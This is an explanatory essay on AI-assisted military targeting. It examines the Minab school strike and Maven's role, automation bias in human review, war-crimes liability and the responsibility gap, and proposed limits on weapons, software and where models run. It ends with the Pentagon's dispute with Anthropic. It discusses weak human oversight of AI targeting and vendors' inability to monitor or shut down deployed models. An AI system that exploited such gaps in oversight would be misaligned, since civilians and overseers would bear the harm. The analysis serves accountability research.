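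Old data put the school on the target list. The building stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a *New York Times* finding that targeting staff relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, since imagery from 2019 should have shown the pitch. The military's imagery may have been older or less clear, or somebody may have failed to recognise what it showed.

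Human decisions kept the error in place. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes to the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Seven years later, the administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, which cut the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, leaders left it out of the planning, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews, which include mapping where civilians live and work, were not compulsory but had become routine. At 20 minutes per target, one person would need about 42 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, while the original ten would have needed just over four.

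*Reliance on Maven* removed another chance to notice the mistake. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on the target lists that had once taken staff hours took several minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not say why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

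If the officials are right, those staff made an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning to mean that somebody or something had checked. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error, since its participants received advice before every chance to correct an answer. Even if Maven worked as its makers intended, it could have made the staff less careful.

The school was already mislabeled when the site entered Maven, and no public evidence shows that Maven's image recognition mistook it for a barracks. The old database entry is probably the most important cause, and an army using paper files could have hit the same building for the same reason. Maven helped staff process the entry quickly, at a scale that left little time for each target, while some of them believed it was also checking the intelligence.

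A reviewer might have spotted the football pitch in seconds from a current picture, but could have studied the database entry alone for 20 minutes without learning anything. The officials are unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon's own inquiry may be less complete. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Until someone conducts and publishes that review, outsiders cannot tell how much each failure contributed.

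Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. The function is useful, particularly if it connects notes like the one from 2019 with the main database. But it also gives staff reason to expect a warning, so they may look even less closely when none appears.

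### How often do people get it wrong without AI?

People make many of these mistakes without AI. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after US forces misidentified their target. Ramos was not using AI when the Rangers fired on the wrong location in Afghanistan. In the two robot experiments, people's first answers, before any advice, were wrong 28 and 35 per cent of the time. So a list of bad strikes in which staff used AI does not show that AI caused them, or that fewer civilians would have died without it.

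People sometimes reject a machine's answer when it is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on the people who bought and built the software, arguing that their choices were central to how it added to the risk of an accident, both on the *Vincennes* and in the Patriot shootdowns. Both explanations can be true, since a computer may identify an aircraft correctly but display the result in a way that a frightened crew misreads.

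The most relevant test would compare the same staff with and without the software, on the same targets and with the same deadline. The nearest public evidence comes from tests in which Army analysts identified objects correctly more often than Maven did. Those tests don't show how well analysts do with Maven's help, or how accurate they would be with a thousand targets to get through in a day.

A human check is most valuable when people and software make different mistakes. Suppose software wrongly approves 10 per cent of civilian buildings as targets, and so does an analyst. If their errors are unrelated, both will approve the same building in only 1 per cent of cases. If both rely on the same out-of-date database, they will make the same errors, and the rate will stay near 10 per cent. The analyst needs a separate source of information and the authority to say no, but does not have to be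 better than the software.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) bases its proposed five-second minimum for human decisions on research into how quickly people understand a changing scene. People cannot form even a basic picture in less than about three seconds. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less. One of the two studies ARI cites tested drivers in simulated automated cars, who know what a road normally looks like. An operator looking at an unfamiliar village through a drone's camera may need longer.

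The proposal also aims to make human approval the legal default. A commander who waived the five-second delay would have to notify Congress, so someone would have to justify removing the person from the decision. This may matter more than the delay. ARI concedes that time is not enough without training, a clear display and commanders who expect operators to question the software. It would add a certificate for each AI system stating its training data, how it fails and where troops should not use it.

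The Patriot cases that ARI uses to support the rule don't support it well. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado case, but the British inquiry put it at about one minute, twelve times the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired. The F/A-18 case supports the rule better, because the director would have learned that a missile was about to leave if the system had required a separate approval after the launchers came to ready. But the exemption for time-critical defences would almost certainly cover a Patriot battery facing what looks like a ballistic missile.

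The rule would not have applied to the Minab strike either, because people had selected the school as a target long before the launch. It also would not slow a large campaign much. One person could give five seconds to each of 1,000 targets in 83 minutes, but would not have time to discover that a building had become a school.

Holbrook and colleagues mention other ways to make people think before they accept advice, such as requiring a period of deliberation before the software shows any, or showing it only when the user asks. Such methods reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook's experiments, participants could take as long as they liked and had to commit to an answer before receiving the robot's advice, and most still deferred to the robot when its advice contradicted their answer. Deliberation probably works better when people can also look for more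 evidence.

Armed forces could also measure whether their reviewers catch mistakes. A headquarters could mix known false alerts into an exercise, without telling the reviewers which were false, and count how many the reviewers rejected. If they rejected 10 per cent, like the hurried reviewer in the table, commanders would know that approval was removing very few errors. The test should also include real targets, since a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the false alerts. It should run at the pace of a real campaign, because reviewers who catch most mistakes at 20 minutes a target may catch very few at 20 seconds.

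## Who is responsible when the wrong people are killed?

A strike can kill civilians without breaking the law of war. A state is responsible for any breach of that law by its agents, but a court can convict a person of a war crime only if the breach was serious and that person had a guilty mind. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) points out that no court can convict a machine. So when people and software share the decisions behind a strike, the state may have broken the law even though no individual committed a crime.

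### The duties of people who plan an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are practical steps for following the other two rules, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon that will do less harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

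Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When governments negotiated the text in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought the phrase could only mean senior commanders. Sari finds that states now read it more broadly. The British military manual includes everyone from commanders-in-chief and their staff to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. By that test, the duty binds the planner who draws a munition's search area and the commander who approves the launch. It probably doesn't bind the engineer who trained the munition's classifier, because the engineer didn't plan an attack.

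The duty is to make every feasible check, so an attacker who does that and is still wrong has not broken it. Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that goes beyond speculation. Sari thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do. In the busy valley described earlier, only about one in fifteen of the munition's matches was correct. An attacker aware of this would fail all these tests, even though the software scored every match above 0.9.

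### Can a weapon verify its own target?

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information about an object, judging how reliable that information is, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. In a planned NATO strike, different staff do these tasks at different stages. An autonomous weapon must do the last task and parts of the first two itself, because the crew have no particular object to check when they launch it.

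The difficulty depends on the design. With the Harpy, people settle the legal question before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. The drone detects the radar signal that defines the target and strikes at once. Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical version of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with learned image recognition. An operator normally assigns each bomb a target, but this version would search an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery, rank what it finds and choose among them. It would rely on visual features that only tend to accompany artillery, and it would have to keep track of the object until it strikes. If it could also adjust its own target profile, it would start to change the legal classification that people had made.

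Proportionality is harder to automate. The weapon could send its data back to a person, which takes time and a working link. It could assess the harm on its own, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI lacks the judgement for this. Or engineers could program it to break off an attack whenever it detects civilians nearby. This option requires the least advanced technology but makes the weapon much less useful, and few places outside the sea and the desert are free of civilian buildings.

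The ICRC accepts that machines may do technical tasks but insists that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so before activating the weapon. Sari replies that this would make every autonomous weapon illegal, a position that neither the ICRC nor most governments take. Sari thinks a machine may do all four tasks if it meets the standard the law sets for people and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. Other things being equal, though, people must do the tasks themselves if they could feasibly do them better.

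The ICRC's position is easier to defend than this suggests. In a stretch of ocean that contains only enemy warships, a commander can know before launch that anything the weapon hits will be a lawful target, without knowing which ship it will hit. Sari would say that verification is still incomplete, but it is hard to see what protection is missing. A commander cannot know this about a valley full of lorries, so Sari's objection is much stronger there.

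### Legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty falls on the ministry that adopts a weapon rather than the company that builds it. Bo and colleagues explain that if the ministry skips the review or does it badly, the state is responsible for that failure, whatever the developers did.

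A review can also help to convict someone later. Reviewers recommend where troops may and may not use the weapon, and these recommendations can go into its manual. A commander who ignores the manual gives prosecutors evidence of intent or knowledge. Reviewers might even face charges themselves. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites the law professor Paola Gaeta, who argues that this is possible if Article 36 binds individuals as well as states. ("AWS" stands for autonomous weapon systems.)

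Targeting software may escape legal review. A program that nominates targets applies no force, so a government can say it isn't a weapon. But Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, which gives lawyers an argument for reviewing such software.

### Criminal liability and the guilty mind

The two main treaties on war crimes set different standards for when an attack on civilians is a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker act "wilfully" and that civilians are killed or injured. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires that the attacker act "intentionally", but a deliberate attack on civilians is a crime even if it misses. The table draws on Bo and colleagues.

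| State of mind | Example | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The user programs the weapon to attack civilians | War crime | War crime |
| Indirect intent | The user is practically certain that it will hit civilians | War crime | War crime |
| Recklessness | The user foresees a risk to civilians and takes it without justification | War crime according to the ICRC and international tribunals, though some lawyers disagree | Not a war crime, in many scholars' view |
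| Negligence | The user fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| Unforeseeable accident | A careful user launches a weapon that fails in a way nobody could have expected | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

Most of the mistakes described so far, if they were mistakes, fall into the lower half of the table. Some countries punish negligence under their own criminal law, and others treat it as a disciplinary matter. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, although a court may count it as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

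It is also unclear whether doing nothing can be a crime, for example when an operator sees a munition diving towards a school bus and doesn't press the abort button. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. But the governments that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Bo expects the question to matter more as people's work shifts from attacking to supervising.

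Prosecutors would also have to establish what the user knew. Some lawyers think users need technical knowledge of how the weapon reaches a result, while others think they need to know only its likely effects. Bo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect everyone to know everything, and say users may assume that people involved earlier acted in good faith. This is fair to the user, but it makes it less likely that anyone who made a decision also knew the risk. Automation bias can also keep a user who trusts the software too much from becoming aware of the risk, and recklessness requires that awareness.

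### Commanders whose subordinates committed no crime

The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish war crimes by their subordinates. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent. The Rome Statute requires only that a military commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. Some lawyers would apply a similar standard to technology and call a commander negligent for not installing an available update that made a weapon more accurate.

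Command responsibility does not solve the problem of intent, because the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A munition cannot commit a crime, and a crew who launched it in good faith have not committed one. A few writers would treat the weapon as the subordinate, but that conflicts with a principle agreed in the UN talks, that governments should not anthropomorphise these systems. The doctrine therefore works best when people misuse a weapon, for instance when an operator deliberately sends munitions into villages and the commander ignores the reports.

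### Software developers

Engineers make some of the most important targeting decisions, but they are the hardest people to hold criminally responsible. The most likely charge is aiding and abetting, because a helper can be far from the crime in time and place. Bo and colleagues describe several obstacles. The engineer's work must have had a substantial effect on the crime and a close enough link to an armed conflict. That link is doubtful for code written in peacetime but easier to show for an update sent out during a war. Prosecutors must also find the right person among programmers, data labellers and designers who may work for different companies and never have met.

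Under the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who knows that a classifier confuses lorries with launchers, but delivers it anyway to meet a deadline, has no such purpose. Aiding also requires a crime to aid, so if the commander acted innocently, the charge against the engineer probably fails for that reason too. The International Criminal Court cannot try the engineer's company, because the statute covers only natural persons.

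### The liability of states

State responsibility is the broadest form of responsibility because it covers every breach of the law of war, including failures to act, and generally doesn't require proof that any individual had a guilty mind. It can also rest on the combined conduct of many officials. A private developer's conduct counts as the state's if the developer acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct.

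States that supply weapons can also be liable. A government that sells an autonomous weapon knowing that the buyer will use it unlawfully may breach its own duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. A separate rule forbids helping another state to break international law, but lawyers disagree about whether the supplier must have intended the breach.

The main weakness is that someone still has to show that the law was broken. An attack that unintentionally kills civilians may still be lawful. Bo and colleagues find no settled standard for how predictable an autonomous weapon must be. The UN group's draft text of June 2026 confirms that states and individuals remain responsible, but it doesn't specify which errors would break the law.

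### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, shows that the argument works by ruling out each party who might be blamed. People normally blame the maker if a machine doesn't meet its specifications, and the user if they misuse a working machine. A machine that learns changes its behaviour as it operates, so its makers cannot predict what it will do. If it also chooses its own targets, the commander doesn't control the result. Blaming the makers or the commander would therefore be unfair, and blaming the machine would be pointless, because it has no consciousness and cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because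 a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

The argument concerns harm that occurs even though everyone acted in good faith and with due care. It doesn't cover a programmer who deliberately sets a weapon to attack civilians, or a commander who uses one carelessly. It is also weaker for current weapons than for the learning machines Matthias had in mind. Engineers can freeze a classifier after training, and some states told Bo and colleagues that they would never use a weapon that keeps learning in the field. But the problem remains, because freezing a model doesn't make it fully predictable.

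One answer is that the commander is responsible for choosing to use the weapon. Miller (2025) argues that leaders are morally responsible for the harm if they deployed a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further and calls any accountability gap the result of a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution. Filler's model is the US Navy, which may remove a captain whose ship collides with another while the captain is asleep, because command includes responsibility for how the crew behave.

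The naval example shows that an institution can always hold someone responsible. But the Navy can remove a captain from command without proving intent, while a war-crimes court cannot convict and imprison someone without that proof. Filler's argument therefore closes the responsibility gap in military discipline, and perhaps in morality, but not in criminal law.

Another reply is that many people can be responsible together. Miller holds that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the risk are each jointly responsible for the outcome. Armed forces can also give a particular person the duty to check something nobody checked before. Oimann objects that responsibility for a weapon's design is different from responsibility for its use in a particular attack, and that earlier writers who offered this reply had not shown how one becomes the other. The objection is weaker when engineers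 write the target profile, because they then make a decision that a commander would once have made.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offer a third answer, which Oimann also describes. Engineers build a bridge to withstand conditions up to an agreed level. If a worse storm destroys it, the deaths are an accident and nobody is to blame. Likewise, if a weapon meets an agreed standard of reliability and still kills the wrong person, that death could be an accident for which nobody is to blame. The comparison is useful but limited, because people who drive over a bridge benefit from it, while civilians get nothing from an enemy's weapon and have no say in how reliable it must be.

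State liability can provide compensation even if nobody is to blame. It does not meet Matthias's and Sparrow's demand for an individual who deserves blame, but compensation may matter more to a family that has lost its home and income.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Long before AI, large organisations had a related difficulty that philosophers call the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a harm that the group seems responsible, but it would be unfair to hold any one member responsible for all of it. Oimann distinguishes this from a responsibility gap because the group can still answer for the harm. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how this happens in air strikes. The person who estimates casualties may think the commander forced an unrealistically low figure, while the commander believes the estimate was sound, so each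 can sincerely blame someone else.

Organisations sometimes blame whoever was closest to the event. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person takes the blame and protects the technology and the people behind it. Elish found that people still held pilots responsible for crashes as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo sees a similar tendency in cases involving self-driving cars.

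The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 fits the pattern. An Army board recommended a reprimand, although in Hawley's view the crews had only done what the Army trained them to do. Jonathan Kwik, whom Bo also cites, calls a human mistake a "forced error" when earlier decisions in the system made it inevitable.

Filler warns that senior leaders may benefit from this, since they can say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent the harm. Requiring a person to approve every strike could make matters worse. There would always be someone on record as having approved the strike, but if that person had only 20 seconds and no other evidence, they may have been unable to find the mistake.

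### Why comparing human and machine error misleads

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate the problem of deaths for which no one can be held responsible. Human soldiers can also kill civilians without committing a crime, for example when they honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank. In his view, autonomous weapons would therefore be a problem only if they left more deaths unpunished than human soldiers do, and he expects them to make fewer mistakes.

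Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison properly. Armed forces publish too little about human targeting errors to provide a baseline. A weapon's accuracy rate comes from a sample of test data and may not hold in a new place. States have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate, whether 50 per cent, 70 per cent or some other figure. Distinction and proportionality also require judgements about context as well as the recognition of objects.

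Bo objects more basically that human and machine errors are hard to separate. People choose the training pictures and write the assumptions into the software, and the software then affects what other people notice. If a mislabelled picture leads a classifier to flag a tractor, and a hurried analyst approves it, calling the result either a human error or a machine error omits part of the cause. Courts that try to blame only one may convict the person closest to the strike, or nobody.

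This is a strong objection to comparing a soldier with a weapon in isolation, but it doesn't rule out testing the same staff with and without the software. Bo doesn't refute Heller's point that honest mistakes already go unpunished, but argues that the law should stop accepting this, particularly when the "mistake" came from a system that was likely to produce it. When Bo wrote in 2025, no prosecutor had brought a case over a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software, so courts had given no guidance.

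### Two invented cases

In the first case, the loitering munition from the valley dives on a lorry carrying irrigation pipes. Its classifier had scored the lorry at 0.93 for "rocket launcher". The driver and two passengers die. Test officials knew that the classifier made errors on long loads, but their warning never reached the commander. The operator had a working video link and eight seconds to abort, but was watching two other munitions at the time.

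In the second case, software nominates a house as a target because an enemy officer's phone is there every night. A second database shows that the officer sold the phone a month ago. An analyst confirms the nomination in 20 seconds without opening that database, and a commander approves the strike. A crew fires an ordinary guided missile, which hits the house as planned, killing a family of five.

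| Rule | The lorry | The house |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify | Broken if a feasible step, such as giving the operator one munition to watch, would have caught the error | Probably broken, since someone could have checked the second database |
| Legal review | Reaches the ministry, if it approved the weapon without acting on the warning | May not apply, because the software applies no force |
| War crime by the person who approved the attack | Fails, because the commander didn't know of the risk | Fails if the analyst and the commander honestly believed the nomination |
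| Command responsibility | Fails, because no subordinate committed a crime | Fails for the same reason |
| Developers' liability | Fails, because they had no purpose of helping a crime | Fails for the same reason |
| State responsibility | Reaches the state if it broke one of the first two duties | Reaches the state through the failure to verify |

Small changes to the facts would make criminal law relevant. If the commander had received the warning and launched the munition anyway, prosecutors could argue recklessness under Additional Protocol I. If the commander had also known that only one match in fifteen would be correct in such a busy valley, prosecutors could argue that the commander knew the munition would hit a civilian vehicle "in the ordinary course of events", which is the Rome Statute's wording for knowledge of a consequence.

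The weapon, the lorry and the deaths would be the same in each version, and only the commander's knowledge would differ. A commander who avoids test reports is therefore safer from prosecution than one who reads them. This is a good reason to make commanders sign for the test results before launch, as Devitt's advance control directive would require.

In the case of the house, the most important decision may have been to set the 20-second limit. Suppose a senior officer set it after seeing an exercise in which reviewers working at that speed missed nine in ten false nominations. That decision looks reckless, but the officer did not choose this house as a target. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that setting a procedure amounts to taking part in the attack. The analyst is much easier to identify and so, like the operator in the first case, is more likely to take the blame.

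A state can be held responsible in both cases, but only if someone establishes what happened. According to Bo and colleagues, states usually investigate their own forces, follow no common guidelines and rarely share details. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry into the Minab strike more than six months later. Digital logs could record the classifier's score, the ignored warning and the 20 seconds the analyst spent on the house. The families could use that evidence only if the state released it or a court obtained it.

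## Should limits attach to the weapon, the software, the place where the model runs or the human decision?

In the second invented case, a guided missile worked correctly but killed a family because software had nominated their house and an analyst had approved it in 20 seconds. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not apply to that strike, since people approved the target. Rules about the software or about what the analyst had to check might apply. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed limits on the weapon, the software that directs it, the place where an AI model runs, and the human decision to attack.

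### The weapon

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments for a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target, on the area and duration of an attack, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. The ICRC repeated its main demands in November 2026, the Turkish news channel Anews reported.

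A ban on targeting people would cover the quadcopters near Bakhmut, which apparently attacked soldiers. The Phalanx would remain legal when it shoots at missiles. The munition over the valley is a harder case because it looks for a type of vehicle, so that ban probably wouldn't apply, even though a crew sits inside the launcher. Using it among civilian lorries would breach the limit on use near civilians. Governments would also have to agree how unpredictable a weapon must be before the other ban applies. A classifier that works well on a test range may be unpredictable in the next valley.

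The main advantage of regulating weapons is that they are physical products. Officials can test a weapon before they buy it, customs officers can stop it at a border, and investigators can take apart the wreckage. Governments have also written such rules before, including the protocol on mines and booby-traps in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under that convention for more than a decade. Its latest review conference lasted five days and ended early on Saturday, 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. They failed because the convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer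 robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, until 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol is one of the options. A mandate to negotiate a treaty would have committed governments to aim for binding rules, whereas the experts can fulfil this one by writing guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the outcome falls short of what the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted, which was a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

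Outside the convention, a large majority of states supports going further. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee vote. They could write a treaty on their own, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. It could be stricter because no single country could veto it. But the United States and Russia never joined the mine ban, and they could stay out of this treaty too.

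Even a strict treaty on weapons would leave two large gaps. It would not cover decision-support systems, so it would not apply to the strike on the house. It would also be hard to verify, because new software can turn a drone that flies a fixed route into one that searches for its own targets. An inspector who examined a Molniya in a warehouse would learn little about how its operators meant to use it.

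The timetable is also a problem. Activists told the Associated Press that armies had so far used self-targeting drones only in select instances. If the Ukrainian adviser who counts dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day is roughly right, their account was already out of date when the conference met.

### The software

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is an example of a rule on weapons within a single armed force. A new autonomous weapon goes through the same checks as any other weapon. Unless the directive exempts it, senior officials also review it twice, once before formal development and once before troops receive it. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official from the office that rewrote the directive, describes these reviews as a simple checklist of existing rules, used to check that the weapon works as it should and complies with US law. The directive doesn't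 regulate research, experiments or prototypes.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. According to a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the memorandum aims, among other things, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. It may have missed the deadline, or finished the text and kept it private, as it did with the April targeting doctrine. The latest public version is still the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

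In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande want the revision to change what counts as a weapon. Their definition covers any agent, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one", that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. They argue that this fits the memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of layers and requires that people be able to monitor and correct an AI system's results, whether or not the system is a munition.

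Their best argument is that if one program assigns targets to a thousand drones, a mistake in that program can affect all of them, and a review of each drone on its own would probably miss it. The definition also depends on what the software *can* do, so an army could not escape the review by adding an approval button to a program that can work without one.

One weakness of the proposal is that Bondar and Mande describe its scope far more broadly than their own definition does. They say the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A translation program that confuses "payment" with "payload" can lead to a death, but it doesn't select or engage anything. Under the broader wording, senior officials would have to review a great deal of ordinary office software.

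The other weakness is that software changes constantly. A missile may stay much the same for years, while programmers may update orchestration software every few weeks. If every update needed two senior reviews, programmers would stop fixing faults or officials would stop reading the files. A workable rule would have to specify which changes require review. Adding a new type of target or lowering a confidence threshold should probably trigger one, but speeding up the map should not.

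The Just Security article proposes a smaller revision that keeps and clarifies the existing categories. The Pentagon would specify how narrow a "specific target group" has to be, so that crews know whether drones may hunt the tanks of a formation that has scattered. It would also decide where to place "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for warfare in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The article agrees with Bondar and Mande that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of connected systems rather than in any one weapon, but disagrees with them about whether to call the network a weapon. The smaller revision would be easier to adopt and would settle real cases sooner, but it would leave the software that nominates targets outside the review until someone wrote a category for it.

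Others worry more about speed than about the definition. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. The former official's account in War on the Rocks suggests that a looser directive might not save much time. According to that account, the main obstacle is that many people inside the Pentagon have wrongly believed the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop. If so, a clearer text would remove most of the delay, and cutting the reviews would remove a safeguard for little gain.

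Governments face the same choice internationally. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems and find that they raise different legal problems. The question for weapons is whether the user can foresee and control what the machine will do, while for decision support it is how far people may rely on the machine when they make legal judgements. Decision-support systems also raise questions outside the law of war, including some under human rights law.

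Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between these systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three, so the choice depends on political will. They still recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. The November conference makes the first option less attractive. The experts have two years and a mandate that covers only weapons, and widening it would require the consent of the same governments that blocked negotiations. A separate process could start sooner among willing states, and it could use what diplomats have already learned about human supervision.

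### The place where the model runs

Companies that sell general-purpose AI models can set their own limits through contracts and by controlling where a model runs. As described earlier, Michael Horowitz argues that a weapon that chooses its own targets usually has to carry its computer, because enemies jam radio links. A company that runs its model only in the cloud would therefore seem to keep it out of autonomous weapons without having to trust the customer.

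OpenAI used this reasoning when it announced a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. By its published account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but only in the cloud, under safety software that OpenAI runs, and not on edge devices. The contract also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause may prohibit very little, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop, so most of the protection depends on keeping the models in the cloud.

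#### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which had tried to keep a firmer limit in its contract. The fullest account of the break is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

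In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a security risk or to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Three days later, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk.

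The Pentagon's strongest argument was that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had offered exceptions to the two restrictions but expected officials to call the company for permission in real time. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be unworkable for a commander with minutes to act. For a related reason, Bondar and Mande want the military to own its orchestration software, so that no chief executive can affect it.

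The two sides said similar things about autonomous weapons. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides disagreed about who would decide if that changed. Two months later, the new targeting doctrine said that US forces might have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

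The California court also found that Anthropic could not enforce the contractual limit by technical means or see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Once the model was running on Pentagon systems, the company could not alter it or shut it down. The restriction on autonomous warfare would therefore have worked only if Pentagon staff obeyed it, or if somebody told Anthropic that they had not.

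#### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and it got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that the designation did not fit the law at issue, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

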